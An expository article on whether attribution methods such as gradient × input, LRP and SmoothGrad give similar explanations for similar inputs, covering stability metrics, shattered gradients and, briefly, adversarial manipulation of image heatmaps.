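# Explanation continuity in attribution methods: why similar inputs should get similar explanations

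## Background: attribution scores, gradients and relevance propagation

An attribution method explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a score for how much it contributed. Explanation continuity is the requirement that nearly identical inputs receive nearly identical scores. Some of the most common attribution methods violate this requirement on ordinary neural networks, partly because of how the networks compute and partly because of how the methods turn that computation into scores.

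### Scores for one prediction

A trained model computes a function f that maps an input x = (x1, …, xd) to a single number f(x). An attribution, or explanation, is a vector R(x) = (R1(x), …, Rd(x)) with one score per feature. A positive score means that the feature raised the output, and a negative score means that it lowered the output. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a two-layer network predicts low strength for a sample of concrete. The sample's below-average cement content and age contribute to the low prediction, while its high blast furnace slag content partly offsets them. A classifier with many classes has one output per class, so the user has to choose which class to explain.

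An image has too many scores to list, so people usually show them as a heatmap, a picture the same size as the input in which red pixels conventionally mark positive scores and blue pixels mark negative ones. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) presents heatmaps for two classifiers that did well on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. For a photograph of a horse, the heatmap for the first classifier, a neural network, highlighted the horse and rider. The second was an older kind of classifier built on Fisher vectors (statistical summaries of small image patches), and its heatmap mostly highlighted the lower left corner, where the photograph had a tag naming its source. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection had such a tag.

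A red patch over the tag suggests, but doesn't prove, that a model relies on it, so Lapuschkin and his co-authors edited the photographs. Removing the tag considerably weakened the Fisher vector model's "horse" decision but barely changed the neural network's. Pasting a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector model's answer from "car" to "horse". Test accuracy had not revealed this fault, but *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that a heatmap can expose it from one test image. This works only if the heatmap is reasonably stable. If a faint change in brightness moved the red patch from the tag to the horse while the "horse" score stayed the same, nobody would know whether to investigate the tag or the horse.

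### ReLU networks

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron takes the outputs aj of the layer below (its inputs), multiplies each by a weight wj, adds up the products and a constant b, the bias, and applies a fixed function to the sum. In a ReLU network (the letters stand for rectified linear unit) that function replaces negative values by zero:

a = max(0, a1·w1 + a2·w2 + … + b)

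The last neuron, the one whose value is f(x), often leaves out the max and outputs the plain sum.

Such a network is linear within regions of its input space. To see why, take an input at which no neuron's sum is exactly zero. Every ReLU neuron is then either on (positive sum) or off (negative sum), and a small enough change of the input switches none of them. A neuron that is off contributes a constant zero. A neuron that is on hands its weighted sum upwards untouched. As long as the pattern of on and off stays the same, then, the whole network is a stack of weighted sums, and a weighted sum of weighted sums is again a weighted sum:

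f(x) = c + g1·x1 + g2·x2 + … + gd·xd

(The constant c makes this function affine, but it is usually called linear.) At the border of a region, some neuron switches on or off. Its sum passes through zero, so neither its output nor f jumps. But the coefficients gi can change across the border, which makes f bend.

### What would change the output, and what makes it up

Each coefficient gi is the partial derivative ∂f/∂xi, the rate at which f changes when feature i changes and the other features stay fixed. Together the coefficients form the gradient of f at x. Backpropagation, the algorithm also used to train networks, computes all of them in one backward pass, which is largely why gradients were an early choice for explanations.

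The simplest way to make scores out of them is sensitivity analysis. Its usual form squares each derivative:

Ri(x) = (∂f/∂xi)²

A common variant, the saliency map, takes the absolute value instead. Both versions remove the sign, and their scores have no direct relation to the size of f(x). Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, note that the squared derivatives add up to the squared length of the gradient, so the scores divide up a local variation of the function rather than its value. For a car detector, in their words, one learns "what makes this image more/less a car?" rather than "what makes this image a car?"

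The difference is visible in heatmaps. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a photograph that a network classifies as "scooter". The empty street has large sensitivity because painting something like a motorbike there would raise the scooter score. But the empty street is hardly what made the network output "scooter".

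Gradient × input is a small change to the formula with a large effect on the meaning. It multiplies each derivative by the value of the feature:

Ri(x) = xi · ∂f/∂xi

Shrikumar and colleagues first proposed multiplying the gradient by the input in 2016 to get sharper heatmaps, according to Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. Ancona and colleagues think the multiplication has a deeper justification. Their example is a linear model of someone's capital in ten years, C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2, where x1 and x2 are two investments. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if the person has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the final capital is 115,000 dollars, of which 105,000 comes from the first investment and 10,000 from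 the second (the paper mistakenly gives 1,000). The ranking is reversed without contradiction, because where to invest and where the money came from are separate questions.

Sensitivity and attribution also have different units. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of networks for geoscience, gives sensitivity in units of output per unit of input and attribution in units of the output. A derivative of 10 dollars per dollar and a contribution of 10,000 dollars therefore measure different quantities. Ancona and his co-authors use "attribution" for both, calling the derivatives "local attribution" and gradient × input "global attribution", although both are specific to one input. Here, "attribution" means a contribution to the output.

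Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, measured how much the two kinds of score differ on a small network. They trained a ReLU network with three hidden layers to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a chaotic model with three variables that meteorologists use as a testbed. The network explained 99.99% of the variance on held-out data. They then pooled each method's scores over 500 states and correlated them. With signs kept, sensitivity scores were almost uncorrelated with gradient × input and its relatives, at −0.08 to 0.02. When only magnitudes were compared, the correlation rose to at most 0.35. I would not generalize from the near-zero correlations, because two of the three Lorenz variables take both positive and negative values, and multiplying by a negative input flips the sign of a score. This cannot happen with inputs that are never negative,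 such as pixel brightness. The weak agreement in magnitude is harder to explain, because sign flips don't affect magnitudes.

Gradient × input scores also add up exactly to f(x) when the network has no biases, unlike the scores from sensitivity analysis. In such a network, scaling the input by a positive factor t scales every neuron's sum by t, so no neuron switches, and f(t·x) = t·f(x). As t approaches zero, the input stays in the same linear region and f(t·x) approaches zero. The constant c of that region must therefore be zero, which leaves f(x) = g1·x1 + … + gd·xd, whose terms are the gradient × input scores.

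This no longer holds when the network has biases. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives a one-neuron example, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the output is 1 and the gradient is 0, so gradient × input gives the only feature a score of 2·0 = 0, even though that feature alone raised the output from 0 to 1.

Gradient × input is the natural standard for judging other attribution methods, because it is hard to justify any other answer for a linear function without a constant term. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) formalizes this in a theorem. If the scores sum to the output, satisfy a sensitivity axiom, and combine linearly when two models are added, then for a smooth enough model f they equal gradient × input plus a remainder, which is zero when f is linear. A ReLU network is not smooth at the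 borders between its linear regions, so the theorem applies to it only through smoothed approximations.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) presents another way to compute scores that add up to the output. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the value f(x) and distributes it backward through the network. The share of f(x) that a neuron or an input feature receives is its relevance. LRP produced the horse heatmaps above, and it also works on some models that are not neural networks.

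An ordinary forward pass comes first, and one keeps the output of every neuron. The output neuron then gets relevance f(x). Next, each neuron k in a layer divides its relevance Rk among the neurons that feed it. Write R(j←k) for the part that goes from k down to j; the parts have to add up to the whole:

Σj R(j←k) = Rk

A neuron j in the lower layer usually feeds several neurons above it and so gets a part from each of them. Its own relevance is their sum:

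Rj = Σk R(j←k)

The same two steps repeat at each lower layer until the relevance reaches the input features, whose scores are the explanation.

Bach and his co-authors illustrate relevance propagation with a network of seven neurons. Neurons 1, 2 and 3 are the inputs, 4, 5 and 6 form the hidden layer, and 7 is the output. Neuron 4 receives input from neurons 1 and 2, neuron 5 from all three inputs, and neuron 6 from 2 and 3. As an example with invented numbers, suppose f(x) = 10 and neuron 7 divides this relevance into 5, 3 and 2 for neurons 4, 5 and 6. Neuron 4 passes 4 to input 1 and 1 to input 2. Neuron 5 passes 1 to each input. Neuron 6 passes 2.5 to input 2 and −0.5 to input 3, which is allowed because the two shares still sum to 2. Input 1 then has a relevance of 4 + 1 = 5, input 2 has 1 + 1 + 2.5 = 4.5, and input 3 has 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which again add up to 10.

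If every neuron passes on exactly the relevance it receives, the total is the same in each layer, and the scores of the input features sum to f(x). This property is called conservation. Montavon et al. compare it to Kirchhoff's law for electrical circuits, which says that the current into a junction equals the current out. In networks with biases, conservation over the input features is exact only if the biases receive no relevance.

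The constraints so far don't determine how a neuron should divide its relevance. Bach and his co-authors define LRP by constraints rather than as a single algorithm, and they use a linear classifier to show that conservation alone is a weak constraint. For example, suppose such a classifier has two features that contribute +5 and −3, so that f(x) = 2. Dividing the 2 in proportion to the absolute sizes 5 and 3 gives scores of 1.25 and 0.75. These sum to 2, but the second feature gets a positive score even though it lowered the output. Scores of 5 and −3 also sum to 2, and they have the correct signs. Versions of LRP differ only in how they divide relevance, and this choice also determines whether their explanations are continuous.

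### Excitation and inhibition

The choice is delicate because most neurons add up both positive and negative contributions. Input j contributes aj·wj to a neuron. The neuron's excitation P is the sum of its positive contributions, and its inhibition N is the absolute value of the sum of its negative ones. If we ignore the bias, the neuron computes max(0, P − N).

For example, a neuron with inputs 2, 1 and 3 and weights 1.5, 2 and −1 receives contributions of 3, 2 and −3. The positive contributions sum to P = 3 + 2 = 5, the negative one has magnitude N = 3, and the output is max(0, 5 − 3) = 2.

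A neuron with P = 2 and N = 0 outputs 2, and so does one with P = 102 and N = 100. The layer above gets the same number in both cases. In the second, though, two large groups of inputs nearly cancel, so a 2% change in either P or N changes the output by about 2, which is its whole value. The alpha-beta rule, a version of LRP, keeps the positive and negative sums apart and divides relevance within each.

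### A network that computes the larger of two numbers

Montavon and his co-authors compare attribution methods on a function small enough to work through by hand, f(x) = max(x1, x2) for two inputs that are zero or positive. A ReLU network can compute it with three hidden neurons and no biases:

f(x) = 0.5·max(0, x1 − x2) + 0.5·max(0, x2 − x1) + 0.5·max(0, x1 + x2)

(They put a further max(0, ·) around the whole sum, which changes nothing, because the sum is never negative.) At the point (2, 1) the hidden neurons have these values:

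| Hidden neuron | Excitation P | Inhibition N | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, x1 − x2) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| max(0, x2 − x1) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| max(0, x1 + x2) | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The output is 0.5·1 + 0.5·0 + 0.5·3 = 2, which is indeed the larger of 2 and 1.

It works at every other point too. Where x1 is larger, the second neuron is off, and the other two give 0.5·(x1 − x2) + 0.5·(x1 + x2) = x1. Where x2 is larger, the first neuron is off, and the other two give 0.5·(x2 − x1) + 0.5·(x1 + x2) = x2. So the network has two linear regions, which meet along the diagonal x1 = x2. The points (2.01, 2) and (2, 2.01) lie on opposite sides of that diagonal, about 0.014 apart, and f equals 2.01 at both.

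## What explanation continuity means and how it is measured

Researchers also call explanation continuity robustness, stability or (low) sensitivity. To put a number on it, Montavon and colleagues look for the pair of inputs between which the explanation changes fastest:

max over x ≠ x' of ‖R(x) − R(x')‖₁ / ‖x − x'‖₂

The numerator is the sum of the absolute changes in all the scores, and the denominator is the straight-line distance between the two inputs. Lower values mean the explanation is more continuous.

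A linear model shows what a "low" value looks like. For f(x) = 3·x1 + 4·x2, gradient × input returns the scores (3·x1, 4·x2). Raising x1 by 1 changes the scores by 3, so the ratio is 3, and raising x2 by 1 gives a ratio of 4. The largest ratio comes from a step of 3 in x1 and 4 in x2. This step has length 5 and changes the scores by a total of 9 + 16 = 25, so the ratio is 5. The measure is therefore 5 even though the model is not erratic.

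Conservation is the reason it can't be lower. If the scores always sum to the output, any change in the output has to appear in the scores:

|f(x) − f(x')| = |Σi (Ri(x) − Ri(x'))| ≤ ‖R(x) − R(x')‖₁

Dividing both sides by the distance between the inputs shows that the measure for a conserving explanation is at least as large as the function's steepest slope. The steepest slope of max(x1, x2) is 1, so no conserving explanation of this function can have a measure below 1.

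The same inequality explains why Montavon and his co-authors assume that f itself is continuous. If f jumped by 1 between neighbouring inputs, conserving scores would have to jump by at least 1 in total. The output score of a ReLU network meets this premise because it is continuous, even though its slope can change abruptly. A class label doesn't meet it, because the label switches as soon as one class's score overtakes another's.

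They also looked at continuity along a path. They moved a handwritten "2" from left to right across the input of a network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and plotted the total relevance in each quadrant of the image. The network's output changed little as the digit moved. The quadrant totals should change gradually as the digit leaves one half of the image and enters the other, but the gradient-based scores swung strongly. Only an LRP variant changed reasonably smoothly.

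### Jumps, steep slopes and Lipschitz constants

Suppose an explanation is a single score, which is 0 when x is below 1 and 1 otherwise. For two inputs 0.01 apart on either side of x = 1, the ratio of the change in score to the change in input is 100. At a distance of 0.0001 the ratio is 10,000, and it grows without limit as the inputs get closer. Gradient × input has this kind of jump on max(x1, x2), where the whole score switches from one variable to the other at x1 = x2.

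The ratio can also grow without limit when there is no jump. The square root of x is continuous at 0, but it is so steep there that the ratio between 0 and 0.01 is 10, and the ratio between 0 and 0.0001 is 100. The Lipschitz condition, which is stricter than continuity, rules this out. A function is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input, and the smallest such L is its Lipschitz constant. The measure used by Montavon and his co-authors is the Lipschitz constant of the explanation. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey that compares attribution methods by their axioms, list Lipschitz stability and continuity as separate axioms and rank Lipschitz stability higher.

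A proof of Lipschitz continuity is mainly useful when it gives the size of the constant, because a function with a very large constant can still change almost instantly. A score that climbs from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.001 has a Lipschitz constant of 1,000, and no user could tell it from a jump. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) gives a bound on the constant for SmoothGrad, a method that averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. The bound is L = G/(2σ), where G is the model's largest gradient and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With G = 1, the bound is 5 when σ is 0.1 and 50 when σ is 0.01. The formula doesn't include the number of features.

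### The case for continuity, and the constant explanation

People seldom read an explanation to learn about only one input. A doctor who learns that a network based its diagnosis on a shadow in the left lung will expect the network to rely on the same shadow in an almost identical X-ray taken a minute later. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) give two related arguments that similar inputs should get similar explanations. First, an explanation is valid around a point only if it stays roughly constant there. Second, someone who uses the explanation to predict how the model would treat slightly different inputs needs it to hold for those inputs too.

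For a ReLU network, the second argument is weaker than it looks. Within a linear region, the gradient predicts every change in the output exactly. At the border, the network switches to a different linear function, and smoothing the scores doesn't produce a single function that works on both sides. A jump in the scores is harmful mainly because the reader gets no warning of it.

A more basic problem is that continuity is trivially easy to achieve. An explainer that returns the same scores for every input has a ratio of 0 and says nothing about any prediction. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, included such an explainer in their tests of a new reliability index:

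index = 1 / (1 + Δ)

Δ is the average distance between an explanation and the explanations of slightly altered versions of the same case. For time series, Sengupta and her co-authors compare consecutive time steps. The constant explainer scored 1.0, while gradient × input scored 0.21. They then trained a linear model on the features that each explainer ranked highest and recorded R², the share of variance that the model explained. It was 0.87 for gradient × input and −0.0002 for the constant explainer. They conclude that reliability is necessary for a useful explanation but not sufficient. Their table gives reason to doubt that it is necessary, since the least stable of the four explainers was the most useful.

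Conservation rules out the constant explainer because the scores must change with the output. It still allows an equally uninformative explainer that gives each of the d features the score f(x)/d. These scores sum to f(x), and their total change equals the change in the output, which is the lowest value the inequality above permits. On max(x1, x2) this explainer scores 1, the best score a conserving method can get. A continuity score is therefore meaningful only alongside a measure of whether the explanation distinguishes features correctly.

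Continuity is also sometimes undesirable. The Fisher vector model relied on the source tag, a small part of each horse photograph, so an explanation that hardly changed after the tag's removal would have hidden the fault. One definition that *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) quotes avoids this problem by requiring stability only under minor changes to unimportant features. But applying it requires knowing which features are unimportant before judging the explanation that is supposed to identify them. Attributions that always show people how to get a different decision also provably cannot always be continuous.

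Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also ask whether the explanation of an erratic model should be steady. They think it depends on the purpose. Someone debugging the model wants an exact trace from output to input, including any background noise that the model uses. Someone who wants to learn about the phenomenon behind the data needs the features that the model uses consistently in the neighbourhood of the input. They suggest that an explanation for this second purpose may have to be more robust than the model itself. Conserving scores can't be, because they vary at least as fast as the model's output.

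### Searching a small neighbourhood

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola see no reason why very different inputs should have similar explanations, so they measure continuity around one input at a time:

L(x) = max over x' with ‖x − x'‖ ≤ ε of ‖R(x) − R(x')‖₂ / ‖x − x'‖₂

They set the radius ε to 0.1 and searched for the worst neighbour with Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier results to choose each trial point. They chose this method because most explainers don't provide a derivative to guide the search. Each search used up to 200 evaluations. For categorical data, where a tiny change to a feature is meaningless, they instead took the maximum over other test examples within the radius.

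On 100 MNIST digits, small perturbations significantly affected all seven methods tested, including gradient × input and a version of LRP. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs around the input, did worst. Because they are slow, LIME and SHAP, which averages what a feature adds to many combinations of the others, were given only 40 evaluations per search. A shorter search tends to find less extreme neighbours, so the true gap between LIME and the faster methods may be even larger. But LIME relies on random samples, so two runs on the same input can differ, and dividing that difference by a tiny distance inflates the ratio.

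They also found a nearly indistinguishable copy of a bullmastiff photograph. A large image classifier gave the two pictures almost the same probability, 0.7308 for the original and 0.7307 for the copy, but their saliency maps were remarkably different.

A search like this can only give a lower bound. The maximum is at least as large as the ratio for any pair of inputs tested, but no finite number of pairs can rule out a larger one. The gap between the bound and the true maximum can be large when the search tests few pairs. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) estimates L(x) for SHAP from 30 neighbours within a radius of 0.1. Suppose the explanation differs sharply from the one at x in 1% of that ball. Thirty independent random draws would all miss that region with probability 0.99³⁰, or about 74%, and it would take about 300 draws to hit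 it with 95% probability.

If the explanation has a jump, the true maximum is infinite, and the reported number mostly reflects how close together the search placed two points on opposite sides of the jump. A better check is to find a pair with a large ratio and repeatedly halve the distance between its points, keeping the change between them. At a jump, the ratio roughly doubles with each halving. For the square root at 0, it grows by a factor of about 1.4, and for a Lipschitz explanation it stays below a fixed value.

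### Relative changes

Doubling every score leaves a heatmap looking the same but doubles L(x). Methods whose scores have very different sizes are therefore hard to compare, and this is why Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, use percentage changes. Their relative input stability is

RIS(x) = max over x' of ‖(R(x) − R(x')) / R(x)‖ / max(‖(x − x') / x‖, εmin)

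The divisions inside the norms are done feature by feature. The neighbours x' must have the same predicted class as x, and the small constant εmin keeps the denominator above zero. In Quantus, a software library of explanation metrics, εmin is 0.000001 by default, and the function returns no value when the prediction changes.

The condition on the prediction keeps the measure from penalizing an explanation that changes because the predicted class changed. But the condition is coarse. A classifier's score for "horse" can drop by half while "horse" remains the top class, and a change in the explanation would then be justified.

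Relative change also exaggerates small differences between values near zero. A score that rises from 0.001 to 0.101 has a relative change of 100, although nobody would notice it in a heatmap, while a score that rises from 1 to 2 has a relative change of only 1. Input values near zero have the opposite effect and make the explanation look stable, because faint noise on an almost black pixel counts as a huge relative change in the input.

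Agarwal and colleagues define two variants for inputs that look alike to a person but not to the model. Relative representation stability compares the change in the explanation with the change in the network's internal activations, and relative output stability compares it with the change in the logits, the raw class scores. They tested seven explanation methods on three datasets and report that several popular ones were unstable. *From Movements to Metrics* (2024) applies all three measures to a network that recognizes human activities from skeleton data. Because that network takes joints, velocities and bones as separate inputs, each explanation needs three values of relative input stability.

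### How the choices change the ranking

None of these measures has a natural threshold. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that no single value is ideal and use their measure only to compare methods, but the comparison depends on several choices.

The choice of norm can change which explainer looks more stable. Suppose that, for the same small step in the input, a single score changes by 1 under one explainer, while 100 scores change by 0.05 each under another. The sum of absolute changes is 1 for the first and 5 for the second, so the first looks more stable. The Euclidean norms are 1 and 0.5, so by that measure the second does. With one score per pixel on a 224 × 224 image, the two norms can differ by a factor of up to 224.

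The radius matters just as much. Suppose one score always changes three times as fast as the input, and another changes at the same rate as the input but jumps by 2 at a distance of 0.15. Within a radius of 0.1, the ratios are 3 and 1, so the score with the jump looks better. Within a radius of 0.2, its ratio exceeds 14, so it looks worse. The shape of the neighbourhood also matters. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola define L(x) with a ball but search a box, because a box is easier to optimize over. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, the corners of a box that allows each pixel to change by 0.1 are 2.8 from the centre, 28 times as far as the edge of a ball of radius 0.1.

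Sengupta and her co-authors use an average instead of the maximum. The average describes what a typical user will see, but it can't show whether the explanation is continuous. If 1% of the neighbours lie across a jump of size 1 and the explanation is otherwise constant, Δ is 0.01 and the index is 0.99, although the maximum ratio is infinite.

Sengupta and her co-authors report that the choice of distance made little difference. When they recomputed their scores with Euclidean, cosine and Wasserstein distances, the rankings of explainers correlated at 0.92 or higher. They tested the explainers on brain recordings, activity sensors and Norwegian electricity load, with 500 random samples and ten seeds. Their main results should be read with caution, because one reported distance, for SHAP across training checkpoints, is −0.29, and a distance cannot be negative. The best method in that table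 is their own, and its distance is zero by construction.

Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, provide a better test of how relative input stability behaves in practice. They explained how uncertain a prediction was, by randomly switching off parts of a network many times and recording how much each feature's score varied. They made 50 perturbed copies of each input and kept those with nearly the same uncertainty. On a wine-quality dataset with 11 features, using a technique that switches off neurons, the results were as follows (lower is more stable):

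| Attribution method | Relative input stability | Rank correlation between reruns |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 4.5 | 0.005 |
| LRP | 24.1 | 0.961 |
| Integrated gradients | 25.9 | 0.967 |
| Gradient × input | 26.2 | 0.966 |
| LIME | 510.4 | 0.128 |

SHAP ranked first on stability, yet rerunning it on the same wine with another random seed put the features in a practically unrelated order. Both results are possible because SHAP spread its scores almost evenly. Their entropy was 2.378, close to the 2.398 of an empty explainer that gives all 11 features the same share. But LIME's scores were nearly as even and it ranked last, so evenness alone doesn't explain SHAP's stability ranking.

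The averages are also fragile. The standard deviation of relative input stability across samples was about 9 times its mean on the wine data and about 22 times on MNIST, so a few extreme samples can determine the ranking. When Schiller and her co-authors switched off connections instead of neurons, LRP went from best to worst among the three methods in the middle of the table. On MNIST nearly all values were close to zero, possibly because tiny changes to the many black pixels count as large relative changes of the input.

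### Unstable explanations and unstable models

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, object that in most tests the model's weaknesses count against the attribution method. In one of their examples, random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel made a network misclassify about half of the perturbed images, and noise of up to 0.06 raised this to 85%. If an explanation changes along with the prediction, the instability may come from the model rather than the attribution method.

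They therefore define two inputs as similar only if they are close to each other and the model's logit for the predicted class differs by at most δ. Their measure, output similarity-based robustness, is the average distance between explanations over such inputs:

OSR(x) = average over similar x' of ‖R(x) − R(x')‖₂

One method finds similar inputs by training a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks in which one produces images and the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones. It trains a new pair for each image to be explained, using about 1,500 copies of that image. This takes 46 seconds for a small colour picture and about 3 minutes for a chest X-ray.

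The measure was tested on a good and a bad model for each of three image collections. The good models were 99.1% accurate on MNIST, 83.9% on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and 94.5% on chest X-rays. The bad ones, trained for only one or two passes over the data, reached about 69%, 57% and 77%. An older measure, which takes the largest change in explanation among nearby training examples of the same predicted class, ranked the attribution methods differently for good and bad models. On CIFAR-10, it ranked integrated gradients last for the good model and fourth for the bad one. In each collection, the new measure ranked the methods in the same order for both models.

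An unchanged ranking fits their aim of separating the method from the model, but it doesn't prove the ranking is right, because a badly trained network computes a different function and a method could really be less stable on it. Their examples also use δ = 5, which is a wide tolerance for a logit. The penalty they print for training the generator disappears only once the logit has fallen by at least δ, which pushes the images away from similarity. The constant explainer would also get a perfect OSR of 0.

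Kiourti and her co-authors also measured fidelity, the correlation between the scores of a group of features and the drop in output when those features are removed. Integrated gradients and gradient × input had low robustness but higher fidelity. SmoothGrad ranked second for robustness but had the lowest fidelity, so they asked whether there is a trade-off between robustness and fidelity.

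## Why gradient-based explanations jump, and what averaging does about it

Gradient × input scores jump at the borders between linear regions. The output f is continuous there, but its gradient is constant within each region and changes abruptly at the border, so the scores do too.

### The jump on the max network

On the max network, the gradient is (1, 0) wherever x1 is larger and (0, 1) wherever x2 is larger. Gradient × input gives the scores (1.01, 0) at the point (1.01, 1) and (0, 1.01) at the point (1, 1.01), although f is 1.01 at both. The scores change by 2.02 in total over a distance of 0.0141, so the ratio in Montavon and colleagues' measure is about 143. Replacing 1.01 with 1.001 raises the ratio to about 1,416, and it grows without limit as the points approach each other. The scores from sensitivity analysis switch from (1, 0) to (0, 1), which gives a ratio of 141 for the first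 pair. The scores from LRP-α1β0, the version of the alpha-beta rule that distributes relevance only over exciting inputs, change from (0.51, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.51).

The jump comes from hidden neurons switching on and off. At (1.01, 1), the neuron max(0, x1 − x2) outputs 0.01 and adds only 0.005 to f. Gradient × input splits this 0.005 into +0.505 for x1 and −0.5 for x2. The neuron max(0, x1 + x2) adds 0.505 and 0.5 to these scores, bringing them to 1.01 and 0. On the other side of the diagonal, max(0, x1 − x2) is off, so both of its large scores disappear. The neuron max(0, x2 − x1) is on instead and contributes −0.5 for x1 and +0.505 for x2.

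The size of the jump depends on the neuron's excitation P and inhibition N. If a neuron in the first hidden layer has no bias and f changes by c per unit of the neuron's output, the neuron adds c·wi·xi to the score of feature i while it is on. These additions sum to c·(P − N), which is zero at the border, where P = N. But their absolute values sum to |c|·(P + N), which equals 2·|c|·P at the border, and the scores change by this amount when the neuron switches off. The jump is therefore largest for neurons in which strong excitation and strong inhibition cancel. On the max network at (1, 1), P and N are both 1 and c is 0.5, so each of the two switching neurons changes the scores by 1. Both move score from x1 to x2, so the total change is 2.

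On the diagonal, f has no gradient. Common software libraries set the slope of a ReLU to 0 when its input is 0, so neither difference neuron contributes and the scores at (1, 1) are (0.5, 0.5). A user who moves from (1.01, 1) through (1, 1) to (1, 1.01) would see three very different explanations of almost the same output.

### The moving digit

The experiment with the moving handwritten "2" shows the effect in a trained convolutional network. The quadrant totals swung strongly for sensitivity analysis and for gradient × input, which Montavon and his co-authors call simple Taylor decomposition. The curves were smoother for deep Taylor LRP, which uses LRP-α1β0 in the hidden layers.

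Gradient × input satisfies conservation apart from the effect of biases, so its four quadrant totals add up to f. Since f changed little as the digit moved, when one quadrant suddenly gains, the others together must lose about as much. Sensitivity scores don't add up to f, so all four quadrants can rise or fall together. Individual pixels probably jump more than the curves suggest, since each gradient × input total sums 196 pixels, whose positive and negative changes can cancel.

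The evidence is limited to curves for one digit and one network, with no value for the continuity measure. A one-pixel shift is also a larger change than it looks, because it alters every pixel along the digit's outline, and the input may cross many borders between two positions. The experiment does show what a person would see when comparing two similar images. Montavon and his co-authors attribute the swings to noise in the derivatives of complex models.

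### Shattered gradients

The noise depends heavily on the network's depth. Samek and colleagues point out that the number of discontinuities in the gradient of a ReLU network can, in the worst case, grow exponentially with the number of layers, and that the gradient changes much more quickly than the prediction does.

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied this in untrained networks with random weights, a single input, and 200 ReLU neurons in every hidden layer. They computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative looked like a random walk. Each neuron that switches on or off adds or removes one random weight, so neighbouring inputs still share most of their derivative. With 24 layers, the derivative looked like white noise, and its value at one input was practically no guide to its value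 at the next, only 0.016 away.

To explain this, they write the gradient as a sum over paths. Each path passes through one neuron per layer and, if all of those neurons are on, contributes the product of the weights along it. They assume that half of the neurons in each layer are on for any typical input, and that a quarter are on for both of two typical inputs. A neuron that is on for the first input then has a one-in-two chance of being on for the second, so a path through L layers that is active for the first has a 1/2^L chance of being active for the second. Paths that are active for just one of the inputs contribute unrelated random numbers. The correlation between the two gradients is therefore 1/2^L, which is about 0.001 for 10 layers and 0.00000006 for 24.

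The plots are better evidence about explanation continuity than the theorem. The theorem assumes that a quarter of the neurons are active for both inputs, which is the overlap that independent coin flips would give, so it describes two ordinary, different inputs. Nearly identical inputs share many more active neurons, and gradients can be stable between inputs that are close enough, even in a deep network.

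The correlation also depends on the network's architecture. Residual networks have skip connections, which bypass a layer's neurons by adding the layer's input to its output. In a simplified residual network with L layers, the correlation falls as (3/4)^L, which is still exponential. Adding batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's values to a standard spread, slows the decline to roughly 1/√L. Scaling down what each layer adds slows it further. Balduzzi and his co-authors predict that in a 100-layer network, a scaling factor of 0.1 raises the correlation from 0.1 to 0.7. Measurements on untrained convolutional networks with photographs from CIFAR-10 showed the same difference between plain and residual networks.

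All of this applies at the start of training. Balduzzi and his co-authors expect shattering to decrease as training proceeds, but it doesn't disappear. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) tested a trained image classifier on a series of images that changed gradually from a photograph to a copy with faint noise (a standard deviation of 0.01). The photograph and the copy looked the same, and the network classified every image in between correctly, but the derivatives for the red, green and blue values of one pixel changed considerably along the way. This was a single illustration, so it doesn't establish how often trained networks behave like this.

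### Choosing the explanation

If small changes to an input change its explanation this much, an attacker can look for one that changes the explanation in a particular way. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues did this with image classifiers in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019). In one example, they imperceptibly altered a photograph of a dog so that its heatmap matched that of a photograph of a cat.

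They started from an image x and a target heatmap T, and adjusted the pixels of a copy x' by gradient descent to minimize

‖R(x') − T‖² + γ·‖g(x') − g(x)‖²

Here g is the vector of the network's class outputs, and γ sets the relative weight of the two terms. The first term pulls the explanation towards the target, and the second keeps the output the same. The formula doesn't penalize large changes to the image, so they checked separately that the original and altered images were similar.

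In a ReLU network, the gradient is constant within each linear region, so the attack's gradient descent has no direction in which to move the pixels. Dombrowski and her colleagues therefore ran the descent on a copy of the network that replaced every ReLU with softplus, a rounded version of ReLU, and then tested the finished image on the original network.

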